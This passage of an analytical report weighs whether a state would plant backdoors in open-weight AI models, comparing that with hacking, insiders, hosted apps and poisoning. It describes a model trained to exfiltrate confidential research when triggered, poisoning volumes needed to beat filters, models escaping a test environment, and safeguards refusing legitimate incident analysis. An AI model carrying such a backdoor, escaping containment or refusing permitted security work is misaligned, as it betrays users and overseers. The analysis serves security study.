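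China also inspects models before they go into service, through a filing system that Kaplan (2026) describes in *The Mole in the Model*, an article for the security company Origin. To check that a model upholds "core socialist values", developers submit lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and regulators test the model themselves. A secret trigger wouldn't be among the test questions, so a regulator could approve a backdoored model without knowing it. But the filing gives the government regular contact with developers before a release, and if a backdoor were exposed, foreign critics would quickly point out that Beijing had tested the model.

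### How many people would know

One person can plant a simple backdoor. Kaplan took a Qwen model with half a billion weights and trained it on a desktop computer with about 200 artificial examples, intending to spend no more than a few minutes on training. The resulting assistant recognised confidential drug research, emailed the details to a fixed address and then answered the user's question as usual.

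Kaplan calls that model "borderline-rubbish". A backdoor in a leading agent would take more work, because Syros and colleagues needed a second stage of training to restore their models' ability, and a model with trillions of weights runs on computers that many engineers share. People would have to write the examples, run the training and make sure that internal tests didn't flag the result. Counting an executive and an intelligence officer, five people seems a reasonable minimum. A state that wanted a working trigger in every release would need to keep that group together for years or replace those who left.

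By the same reasoning as for independent users, if m people each have a chance r of revealing the secret in any year, the chance that it gets out within T years is

**1 − (1 − r)^(m × T)**

Over five years this gives:

| People who know | r = 0.1% a year | r = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 50 | 22% | 92% |

Nobody knows r, the rate at which insiders leak, for an AI laboratory. The Crypto AG case shows that it can be very low, since the secret survived for decades even though several governments shared it. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation of the Swiss findings with added commentary, notes that Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged the algorithms of the weakened machines among themselves. But most of the people who knew were intelligence officers, who had chosen secret work and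 faced punishment for talking. AI researchers may be more likely to leak, because they have not chosen secret work and can often find jobs abroad.

Keeping the group small also means that colleagues who don't know about a backdoor may remove it. Frutiger did this to the Syrian machines, and Caflisch nearly did it to a whole production run. In a laboratory, an engineer might notice odd examples in the training data and delete them, or repeat the final stage of training from an earlier saved copy of the model. Colleagues may also discover the backdoor on their own, as Frutiger did at Crypto.

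A leak would be worse for the state than a technical discovery. An outsider who finds the trigger proves only that the backdoor exists, but an insider could hand over the trigger, the training examples and the messages that ordered the work, which would also show that the backdoor was deliberate and that the state ordered it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that outsiders find the trigger and a 50% chance of blame if they do, so the chance of blame is 5%. Adding a 20% chance of a leak, after which blame is certain, raises the total to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 24%. Most of the risk of retaliation in this example comes from leaks by the planter's own people, which a better trigger would not prevent. A leak would also cast doubt on everything else the developer had released, which would hurt it commercially.

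### Evidence of an order

No public evidence shows that any state has ordered a developer to plant a backdoor in an AI model. Kaplan looked for such evidence and found none, despite working for a company that would benefit from alarm about backdoors. Kaplan did find that China requires models to follow the party's values, a requirement the government announced openly. States have ordered the sabotage of other commercial products, as the Crypto AG files show, and the NSA reportedly did something similar with Dual EC.

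Finding no evidence that a government ordered a backdoor is less reassuring than finding no trigger. Thousands of people can search a model's weights, but only a few would know about an order or have records of it. The Swiss police closed their investigation of Crypto AG in 1995 without finding proof of who was behind the company, although another part of the Swiss government had known for more than a year.

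## The cost of exposure to companies and exports

For China, the market loss M includes more than one company's sales, because the government has made spreading Chinese open models a national policy.

### What China would be risking

*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), issued by China's State Council, told every ministry and provincial government to promote open-source AI. It asked for "internationally influential open-source projects" and encouraged universities to count open-source work towards students' course credit. President Xi Jinping endorsed the policy at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity". If someone now found a Chinese backdoor,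 it would embarrass Xi in front of the 29 countries that founded a new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai in July 2026.

If a backdoor were exposed, developers could lose revenue from what they sell alongside their free models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, explains that Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service, and that Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. DeepSeek published one model in a number format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, which could help Chinese chipmakers. China could also lose influence. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards as well.

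The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party see this as a plan to make other countries dependent on China. Their November 2026 report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommend combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees say "the monetization phase has begun", citing new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They also found that the United States has no open model that competes on both price and performance. According to Bot Mutiny, their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven.

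Other analysts see less state planning behind the open releases. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives five explanations, several of them commercial, such as the low cost of training Chinese models and the pressure that free models put on American rivals' prices. A firm might release its weights for these reasons without any instruction from Beijing. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi's next theme in the speech was keeping AI "secure and controllable", and thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two themes. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that Chinese officials use "open source" so loosely that the phrase could cover a policy without open models.

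China may already be moving towards limiting foreign access to its most capable AI models. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* describes talks about this in the summer of 2026 between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. Kotasthane and colleagues expect restrictions to begin around late 2028. If they are right, a backdoor exposed in 2030 would cost China less than one exposed today, though the latest models would also reach fewer foreign targets by then.

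China also gets influence from popular models without planting anything in them. Analysts at the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argue that widespread adoption gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Sharma thinks China's power comes from being the supplier that everyone must return to for the next release. A backdoor would risk that influence for a much narrower gain.

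### Huawei and ZTE

The House committees compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Bloomberg later published the two best-known allegations of actual backdoors in Huawei's products.

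In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone, a British phone company, had found "hidden backdoors" that could have given Huawei access to Vodafone's fixed-line network in Italy. Hill's *Vodafone found backdoors in Huawei equipment* says the story relied on Vodafone's security briefings from 2009 and 2011 and on people involved. Vodafone confirmed the flaws but rejected the word "backdoor". In a statement quoted by Mobile Europe, it said the feature was Telnet, a common tool for diagnosing faults, which Huawei had failed to remove after development. It also said nobody could have reached the feature from the internet. According to Reuters' *Vodafone found security flaws in Huawei equipment in 2011, 2012*, Vodafone had no evidence of unauthorised access, and Huawei said it had corrected the flaws at the time and denied concealing backdoors.

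Nothing in this account shows intent or a government's involvement, so it doesn't meet the definition of a state backdoor. The account also changed few minds. Meyer (2019), in *Huawei*, had reported two months earlier that Vodafone's chief executive was asking the United States to show its evidence against Huawei. Bloomberg's editorial writers called the Italian story a "smoking gun", but Asia Times noted that officials in several countries still saw no evidence that Huawei had used its equipment maliciously.

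The Australian allegation is more serious. In a December 2021 report carried by Data Center Knowledge, Bloomberg said that Australian intelligence officials had told their American counterparts in 2012 about an intrusion into Australia's phone networks, which began with a Huawei software update that contained malicious code. Nearly two dozen former national security officials confirmed the breach and the sharing of intelligence about it. The code worked like a wiretap, sent information to China and deleted itself after a few days, according to MSSP Alert's *Huawei Allegedly Hacked Australian Telecom 10 Years Ago*. Vumetric's *US distrust of Huawei linked in part to malicious software update* (2021) reports that Australia's intelligence services blamed Chinese intelligence, which they believed had infiltrated the ranks of the Huawei technicians who maintained the equipment.

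Huawei denied this too, saying in its *Media Statement on the Bloomberg Report* that its equipment contains no malware, that nobody could install a tampered update, and that it has no access to a customer's network without written permission. Global Times reports that the Australian phone companies Optus and TPG also denied the story. If the story is true, it is the closest precedent for the case considered here, since Chinese intelligence would have used a national champion's product against the company's own customers, perhaps without its managers' knowledge. But the code reportedly deleted itself, so outsiders have nothing to examine.

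Britain scrutinised Huawei more closely than most countries did. Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where staff examined its products, and an oversight board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on the work each year. In 2019 the board found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The South China Morning Post quotes the cyber security centre's view that the defects were not "a result of Chinese state interference", but a range of attackers could exploit them.

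ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* describes the following year's findings, including one especially serious flaw that was fixed before anyone exploited it. The centre again saw no sign of state interference. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* quotes the board as still offering only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The centre had struggled for years to confirm that the source code Huawei gave it was the code running in British networks. A buyer of open weights has a similar problem, since a developer's description of its training data is hard to check against the weights.

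Governments have excluded Huawei from networks even though, Sharma writes, there is still no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a Huawei backdoor for state espionage. Australia kept it out of the national broadband network in 2012 and out of 5G mobile networks in 2018. The US telecoms regulator barred it from subsidised networks in 2020, and Britain ordered its removal from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

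Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks. Approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. American taxpayers are paying for this programme, which people often cite as the price of trusting Chinese technology. Huawei and ZTE lost only the future sales to those networks, so the removal costs shouldn't be counted in M. A government that wished the United States harm might even count them as a gain.

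### Distrust or chip controls?

Huawei's revenue fell by 28.6% in 2021, to 636.8 billion yuan (about $100 billion), mostly because of US trade restrictions rather than distrust of the company. The US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and in 2020 it stopped foreign factories from using American tools to make chips for the company. Huawei could then no longer get the advanced chips its phones needed, and it sold Honor, its budget phone brand.

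The company's accounts for 2020 and 2021 help separate the two causes. Revenue from phones and other consumer products fell by 50%, from 482.9 billion to 243.4 billion yuan. Revenue from the network equipment that governments had been warning about fell by only 7%, from 302.6 billion to 281.5 billion. Sales fell by about 30% in China, where few customers worry about Chinese spying, and by slightly less in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so distrust can't explain the fall.

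The 7% is also an inexact measure of distrust. It includes the effect of a construction boom ending in China, where phone companies had finished much of their 5G network, and leaves out orders Huawei would have won if Australia, Britain and others had let it compete. Still, *Huawei*, an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, describes Huawei as remaining the world's largest maker of network equipment despite the bans.

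The two causes are also linked. In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. It reversed the decision in July, after American chip controls forced Huawei to look for new suppliers whose parts British experts could not vouch for. The foreword to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) says that work on the effects of the American sanctions helped delay publication.

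ZTE's case is clearer. In April 2018 the US government barred American companies from selling parts to ZTE for seven years, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks, whereas years of warnings about spying had done it no comparable harm. It recovered only after it agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and put $400 million in escrow, and the government lifted the ban in July.

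In the inequality, the heaviest losses therefore came from retaliation (R), of a kind the United States already uses against Chinese AI. Besides the chip controls, it has put Zhipu, a leading Chinese laboratory, on the same blacklist as Huawei. Washington could go further after an exposure, for example by blacklisting Moonshot or making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. According to Sharma, the Trump administration was already weighing both in the summer of 2026, although nobody had found a backdoor.

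### American companies after Snowden

The best evidence of how exposure affects a country's companies comes from the United States. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency collected data from Google, Microsoft, Apple and other American companies. Another document described NSA staff intercepting routers on their way to foreign customers and fitting them with surveillance implants. A photograph showed them opening a box from Cisco, the American network equipment maker. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama.

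The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2013 that American cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years, assuming foreign competitors took 10% to 20% of their business abroad. James Staten, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought the loss could reach $180 billion across the whole hosting and outsourcing market.

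In 2015 Forrester put the likely loss at $47 billion, about a quarter of Staten's figure. The think tank instead said the cost would probably far exceed its original estimate of $35 billion. Nobody could measure the actual loss, because nobody knows what the companies would have sold if Snowden had stayed silent. But the industry was not ruined. Annual revenue at Amazon's cloud business rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016.

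The clearest losses were in sales to governments and in countries that already had other reasons to buy elsewhere. China's central government had 60 Cisco products on its approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014, and Chinese suppliers filled most of the new places on the list. Cisco's orders in the autumn of 2013 fell by 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia, although those economies were also slowing. In December 2013 Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's for a $4.5 billion contract. A Brazilian official blamed the NSA, while the defence minister cited price and technology sharing.

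Most other customers stayed, probably because no European company offered a cloud service to match Amazon's. Chinese open models have a similar advantage. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. But the advantage is weaker, because a customer can replace a model more easily than a cloud provider that holds all its data, and because the best closed American models are ahead of the Chinese ones.

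The Snowden case also shows that a state will sometimes take this risk. The United States had the world's most valuable technology industry when the NSA was intercepting routers and promoting Dual EC, the weakened random number generator. The commercial cost received much more attention after Snowden's disclosures. In December 2013 a review group appointed by Obama recommended that the government not undermine commercial software, partly because of the harm to American companies.

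### Accusations without public proof

Kaspersky, a Russian company that sells antivirus software, lost its American business without any public proof of a backdoor. In 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove the company's products. Newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky said its software had flagged the files as malware and uploaded them, as it does with any suspicious file, and that the company then deleted them. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned sales of the software altogether, mainly because of what Russia could force the company to do. People make a similar argument about China's intelligence law.

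Kaspersky moved some of its data processing to Switzerland and opened a centre in Zurich where customers could inspect its code. Its North American sales fell by a quarter in 2018, but its worldwide revenue grew by 4% to $726 million. In 2024, the year it left the United States, it reported record revenue of $822 million.

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military agents had hidden tiny chips on the circuit boards of Supermicro, an American server maker, during manufacture in China. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

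Supermicro's shares lost about 41% of their value in a day, though they were already vulnerable because Nasdaq had delisted the company that summer over late accounts. Its customers reacted much less, and revenue rose from $3.4 billion to $3.5 billion in the financial year that included the story. Those customers could look for the chips themselves, and the best-known of them said publicly that they had found none. A developer accused of planting a hidden trigger could not get such quick support from its customers, because they have no equally good way to check.

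In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The suspicion had some basis, because American lawmakers had proposed requiring chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the Cyberspace Administration published no evidence of any. Chinese officials discouraged companies in China from buying the H20, and in October Nvidia's chief executive said its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had dropped from 95% to zero. The accusation was only part of the cause, because the United States had blocked H20 sales from April to July. Nvidia's worldwide revenue that autumn was still 62% higher than a year earlier.

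In these cases, an accusation without public proof cost the accused company a lot in markets where the accusing government could control what people bought, but little elsewhere. Governments didn't need public proof because they judged the risk from the company's home country or from intelligence they didn't publish. Australia shared its findings about the Huawei update privately in 2012, and the public heard about them nine years later. So a state could lose an allied group of markets if just one agency found its backdoor and told its partners, even if the backdoor was never exposed in the sense used here.

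### "Exposure would ruin the champion"

The risk of commercial losses doesn't necessarily deter a state from planting a backdoor. The precedents don't support the claim that exposure would ruin a national champion, or that no state would take the chance. Even a ruinous loss may be worth risking if exposure is unlikely enough. If losing the champion would cost 100 units and the chance of exposure is 1%, the expected cost is one unit, so a backdoor with an expected gain of two units is worth planting.

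A further objection is that China has already lost much of the business that exposure would put at risk. Interconnects described companies that already refuse Chinese models, and Sharma notes that a defence bill passed in December 2025 ordered the removal of DeepSeek's models from the Pentagon's systems within 30 days.

Other customers might never leave. Mark Montgomery, a security expert quoted by Smalley, thinks companies will always "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. Sometimes they have better reasons than saving money. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the company used GLM 5.2,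 a Chinese open model.

Both objections are right about some customers, and a simple rule shows which. Let x be the chance, in a buyer's opinion, that the model has a backdoor that somebody will use against the buyer. Let D be the damage this would do, and B the amount the buyer saves by choosing the model over the next best one. The buyer should use the model as long as

**x × D < B**

Suppose B is $1 million. The table shows what four buyers do when x is 2%, to represent today's suspicion, 10% after a different Chinese developer is exposed, and close to 100% after this developer is exposed.

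| Damage (D) | x = 2% | x = 10% | x near 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Uses it | Uses it | Uses it |
| $5 million | Uses it | Uses it | Leaves |
| $20 million | Uses it | Leaves | Leaves |
| $200 million | Already refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Proof of a backdoor makes a difference to buyers who could lose between $1 million and $50 million, because they accept a 2% chance of a backdoor but not a near certainty. Suspicion alone has already deterred a buyer with $200 million to lose, such as a bank or an arms manufacturer, and a buyer with $0.5 million to lose doesn't care much either way. The argument that buyers have already priced in the risk therefore holds except in the middle of the market, and nobody has measured how large that middle is.

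But exposure wouldn't raise x to 100% for everyone. A food delivery company might decide that a foreign intelligence service has no interest in it, and keep the model. Other companies could filter out the trigger once it was public, although they would have to wonder whether there was a second one.

Proof of a backdoor would also make foreign customers less willing to use Chinese models. Cheung and Wang quote Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, who told an interviewer that the company has to release its weights to reach American customers because "people just don't accept your API", meaning access through Zhipu's own servers. Customers who distrust a Chinese server will run a Chinese model on their own machines, and IANS reports that even the House committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. A proven backdoor in the weights would show these customers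 that running the model on their own machines isn't enough to protect them, and Chinese developers would have no obvious way to win them back.

Political support would probably weaken as well. More than 230 companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter in 2026 warning the US government against broad restrictions on open models. They would find it much harder to defend Chinese models after someone published a working backdoor trigger. A ban might then force out customers who would have stayed for the price, as happened to rural phone companies that used Huawei equipment.

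The 10% column in the table also shows why M is larger for the state than for the developer. Exposing one Chinese company would make buyers more suspicious of the others, which are subject to the same laws and, as Kotasthane and colleagues note, build on one another's models. Suppose five Chinese developers each have foreign business worth 10 units to the state. If the exposed company loses 60% of its business and the other four lose 20% each, the state loses 6 + 4 × 2 = 14 units, more than the exposed company's whole foreign business. If the expected gain from the backdoor is one unit, and one ignores blame and the cost of planting, planting is worthwhile when the chance of exposure is below 1/6 (17%) counting only the exposed company's loss, or below 1/14 (7%) counting the losses of all five.

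## Other ways to get the same intelligence, and the full comparison

Whether a state should risk the losses from exposure depends on V, the value a backdoor adds to what the state can already get by other means. States that spy have several such means, which differ in yield, cost, precision and the consequences of getting caught.

### Breaking in

Salt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against phone companies, shows how much an intrusion can yield. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) reports that the hackers breached at least nine major American providers, including Verizon and AT&T. They also targeted the phones of leading politicians, including then-candidate Donald Trump. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of companies. The stolen data can let Chinese intelligence follow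 people's communications and movements around the world, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory signed by agencies from 13 countries.

The hackers did this with ordinary techniques. They took over routers, the machines that direct traffic through a network, by exploiting publicly known flaws, including one in Cisco equipment that dated from 2018. The agencies had seen no use of zero-days, flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. Once inside, the hackers added their own addresses to the routers' access lists, copied passing traffic and used the links between companies to enter other networks. They had been active since at least 2021.

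These routes stayed open despite warnings. In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA, the US cyber defence agency, found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. CISA kept the report secret for four years, according to Gallagher. In November 2025 the telecoms regulator voted to roll back security rules that Salt Typhoon had prompted, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025). DiMolfetta's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) reports that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data centre space and network links in the United States. One of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. A backdoor that delivered only phone records would add very little to what these routes already provide.

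An intruder can lose access, though. T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues spent months looking for suspicious activity, then cut the cable of a compromised machine. SC Media credits this early detection with saving the company from a wide breach.

QTFY, a hacking group that American agencies named in August 2026, worked on a larger scale and often failed. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces it to Nanjing Xinjiuwei, a company that does business with units of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The group's scanning system, QScan, held more than 200 exploits and carried out over two million tasks on one day in 2024. In May 2024, the group used a flaw in Check Point's security equipment to take data from more than 300 organisations, including American defence contractors,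 financial institutions and universities. By comparison, the hypothetical backdoor with 10,000 users reached five organisations.

Eight of the 23 entries in the advisory's timeline are failed attempts to break in. One targeted the US Senate, yet Justice Department (2026), the press release about the case, lists the Senate among QTFY's victims. Official lists of victims may therefore overstate what hackers obtained. Beijing denies the American claims, according to Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026).

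Another contractor's prices give an idea of the cost. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced an indictment of employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company that worked for at least 43 bureaus of the state security and police ministries. According to the indictment, i-Soon charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked, and more if the customer wanted the contents analyzed.

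These prices limit what a backdoor is worth. If a contractor will deliver an inbox for $75,000, a backdoor that delivers the same inbox saves the state at most $75,000, plus the value of any reduction in risk. If the five organisations in the invented example each lost 20 inboxes, the 100 inboxes would be worth $7.5 million at i-Soon's top price, while Alibaba's cloud business takes in billions of dollars a year. The limit doesn't apply to an inbox that no contractor can get into at any price, so a backdoor's value has to come from targets like that.

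### The price of an exposed intrusion

Investigators exposed Salt Typhoon, and many governments blamed China for it. In the inequality's terms, d and b both turned out to be about 1, yet China has faced few consequences. The US Treasury sanctioned one contractor, Sichuan Juxinhe, in January 2025. The Trump administration then planned sanctions on the Ministry of State Security, but halted them to protect a trade truce, according to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. Under the truce, China held off on requiring licenses for rare earth exports. Axios reported in December 2025 that the administration had not publicly responded to the campaign.

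The market loss was also close to zero, because the three companies that the 2025 advisory links to the campaign sell services to China's intelligence agencies and have no well-known products abroad. A state that uses such contractors does not put a national champion at risk.

QTFY lost somewhat more when the Justice Department seized the domains used by QScan and by QTRouter, a network of hijacked devices that hid where attacks came from. Both tools stopped working because their programs contained fixed references to those domains (Greig 2026, *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*). A group in this position can write new tools, but nobody can update the saved copies of a model.

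### Flaws that companies must report

Chinese law gives the state a supply of ways to break into computer systems. Since 1 September 2021, companies that supply hardware or software in China, including foreign companies operating there, have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. According to the law firm Garrigues, the rules also cover network operators and independent researchers. The state therefore learns about flaws before manufacturers have repaired them, when they are most useful to an intruder.

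The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* describes an Atlantic Council study which found that the reports reach state-sponsored hackers. The QTFY advisory says that in September 2021 a state testing centre was passing flaws to the Ministry of State Security for review before publishing them. It also says that QTFY's parent company had a business relationship with the centre's Jilin branch. This doesn't show that any particular reported flaw ended up in QScan.

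China's foreign ministry says the rules are meant to prevent leaks of information about flaws, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The same article describes leaked messages in which i-Soon employees discussed getting from the police ministry zero-days that researchers had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest.

The rule requires almost nothing of the state, and because it is public, the state doesn't risk being caught. It also makes a backdoor less valuable, since a state with a steady supply of unfixed flaws has less need of another way in.

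### Data sent to hosted apps

People who use a Chinese developer's app or paid service send their questions and files to the developer. Remler (2026) explains in *Red Lines* that developers route requests to services hosted in China through Chinese infrastructure. Where developers store data overseas, they still allow sharing within the company and promise to comply with "lawful" government requests, which users cannot appeal to an independent court. The security company Feroot found that DeepSeek's web login page contained links to the infrastructure of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company.

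A hosted service can also do much of what a backdoor does. Remler points out that a customer has no technical means of checking that the model answering is the one advertised, or that nobody altered the answer on the server. The operator could insert flaws into code written for one chosen account and stop at any time, which is control that a planted trigger doesn't allow. Tampering on a server also leaves nothing in the public weights for a scanner to find.

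The method is cheap and precise, but it reaches only people willing to send their data to China. Governments have also acted against hosted apps without proof of spying, as when Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's in January 2025. If a developer were proven to have tampered with answers, it would lose hosted customers, though some might switch to running the open weights themselves. Exposure of a backdoor in those weights would probably harm the developer more, because customers could no longer trust that alternative.

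### Recruited insiders

An insider can steal files that a company would never give a Chinese model. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. A backdoor in Qwen could have delivered these files only if Google had let Qwen read them.

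*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI systems, rates recruited employees as moderately likely to attack a model. They already know how the systems work and where the monitoring is weak, but they risk prosecution for espionage. The report gives no case of a spy poisoning a model. Recruiting an insider is the most precise of these methods but among the slowest, because each recruit usually gives access to only one organisation and can change jobs or be caught at any time.

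Insiders could also make a backdoor more useful. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an insider could put the trigger phrase in files that a company's coding agent would read. A state with someone inside the company needs the agent less, but adding one odd line to a file is safer than copying thousands of documents.

### Poisoning a rival's model

A state can also try to plant a backdoor in a foreign company's model. This would reach organisations that refuse Chinese models, including much of the American government. Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers and describe two main routes. One is to put poisoned text on public websites and hope that a developer trains on it. The other is to tamper with the private data used for post-training, which usually requires an insider.

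They call the public route "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control whether the text gets through the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Some arithmetic shows how much the filters help. If a share F of the poisoned text gets removed and the attack needs N tokens to survive, the attacker must publish

**N / (1 − F)**

tokens. Banerjee and Aarne take N to be 287,000, from the result that 250 documents are enough. With a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker needs 287 million tokens. This is still only 0.0003% of the 100 trillion on which they imagine a very large model training.

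The formula assumes that each document has the same independent chance of getting through, which favours the attacker because a filter that recognises the poison's style might remove all of it. The estimate also assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model this large. Banerjee and Aarne cite Pliny's jailbreak of DeepSeek-R1 as a successful poisoning attack, but the evidence that poisoning was involved is weak.

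The attraction of this route is that the market loss falls on someone else. In a fictional scenario that opens their report, Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding agent, and after its discovery Chinese companies gain market share. M then becomes a benefit to the attacker. Let B be the value of the business its own companies win. The condition for poisoning becomes

**p × V > d × (b × R − B) + K**

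If B is larger than b × R, the attacker gains from exposure. But p would usually be low, and a rival that hosts its model can replace it as soon as someone finds the backdoor. A victim government that could prove the attack might also retaliate much more harshly than it does over ordinary spying.

### Open pressure

A state can use foreign dependence on its models without hiding anything. Its companies can change the licence on the next release, charge more, or withhold the release from some countries. In a subtler example from Remler, Alibaba gains influence over chip design as Qwen becomes the default model for phones and other devices, because the company can share or withhold the information that chipmakers need to run Qwen efficiently.

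Developers already control who gets a model first. In 2026, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave early access only to selected security partners. It did so for safety reasons, but a government could ask for the same arrangement to favour friendly countries.

Open pressure produces concessions, so it can replace only the coercive uses of a backdoor. It is also slow, because a country that loses access to the next release keeps the weights it already has. An American company that sells access to a closed model can cut a customer off immediately. Pressure also drives customers to look for other suppliers, as China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan did in 2010. Still, China's leverage over rare earths seems to have protected it from sanctions over Salt Typhoon, so open pressure can also reduce the consequences of using the other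 methods.

| Method | Yield | Cost | Precision | Price if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Calls, emails and files from hundreds of organisations | Low | High, with many failures | Some charges and seizures; little harm to exporters |
| Hosted apps | Whatever users send | Almost none | High | Bans and lost hosted customers |
| Recruited insiders | Secrets of one organisation | Years of work | Very high | Prosecution and a diplomatic dispute |
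| Poisoning a rival's model | Unproven | Low from outside, high with an insider | Very low from outside | Retaliation; the rival loses customers |
| Open pressure | Concessions | Lost goodwill | By country or company | Customers find other suppliers |
| Planted backdoor | A few organisations, or sabotage | Low, apart from secrecy | Low, because the planter can't see who runs the model | Champion's foreign business, plus retaliation |

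The 48-hour rule belongs with intrusion, because it supplies flaws for intruders to use.

### AI that finds flaws

AI is changing the value of intrusion, but it isn't obvious in which direction, because both attackers and defenders can use models that find software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Zhipu's models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

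If AI gives intruders more ways in, a backdoor adds less. If it helps defenders repair nearly everything, a hidden trigger might be one of the few ways left. Which effect wins depends on how quickly organisations install repairs. If f public flaws a year affect an organisation and it takes t years to fix each one, the average number open at any moment is

**f × t**

Suppose 10 such flaws a year affect a company that takes 30 days to repair each one. On average, it has 10 × 30/365, or about 0.8, open at a time. If AI raises the number of flaws to 50 a year and the company works no faster, the average rises to 4.1. If AI also cuts the repair time to three days, the average falls to 0.4. The company is safer only if its repair time falls by a larger factor than the number of flaws rises, which here means repairing each flaw in less than six days.

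Organisations differ greatly in how quickly they fix known flaws. Salt Typhoon was still getting into routers through a flaw that had been public for years. AI will probably make slow organisations easier to enter, and a backdoor would add almost nothing against them. AI may make careful organisations harder to enter, which would raise V for those targets, but they are also more likely to test a foreign model, restrict its tools or refuse to use it.

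AI also makes one of the four possible gains harder to obtain, because flawed code has to get past review, and a model that can find flaws in the Linux kernel can also look for them in new code. Zhipu has offered to scan open-source projects for such flaws.

The 48-hour rule could also give China a temporary advantage. Remler describes it as applying to Chinese entities in general, which would include AI companies whose models find flaws in other people's software. The state could then learn of thousands of flaws before anyone had repaired them, while foreign intelligence services would have to find the same flaws themselves or wait for them to be announced.

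### Targets that other methods can't reach

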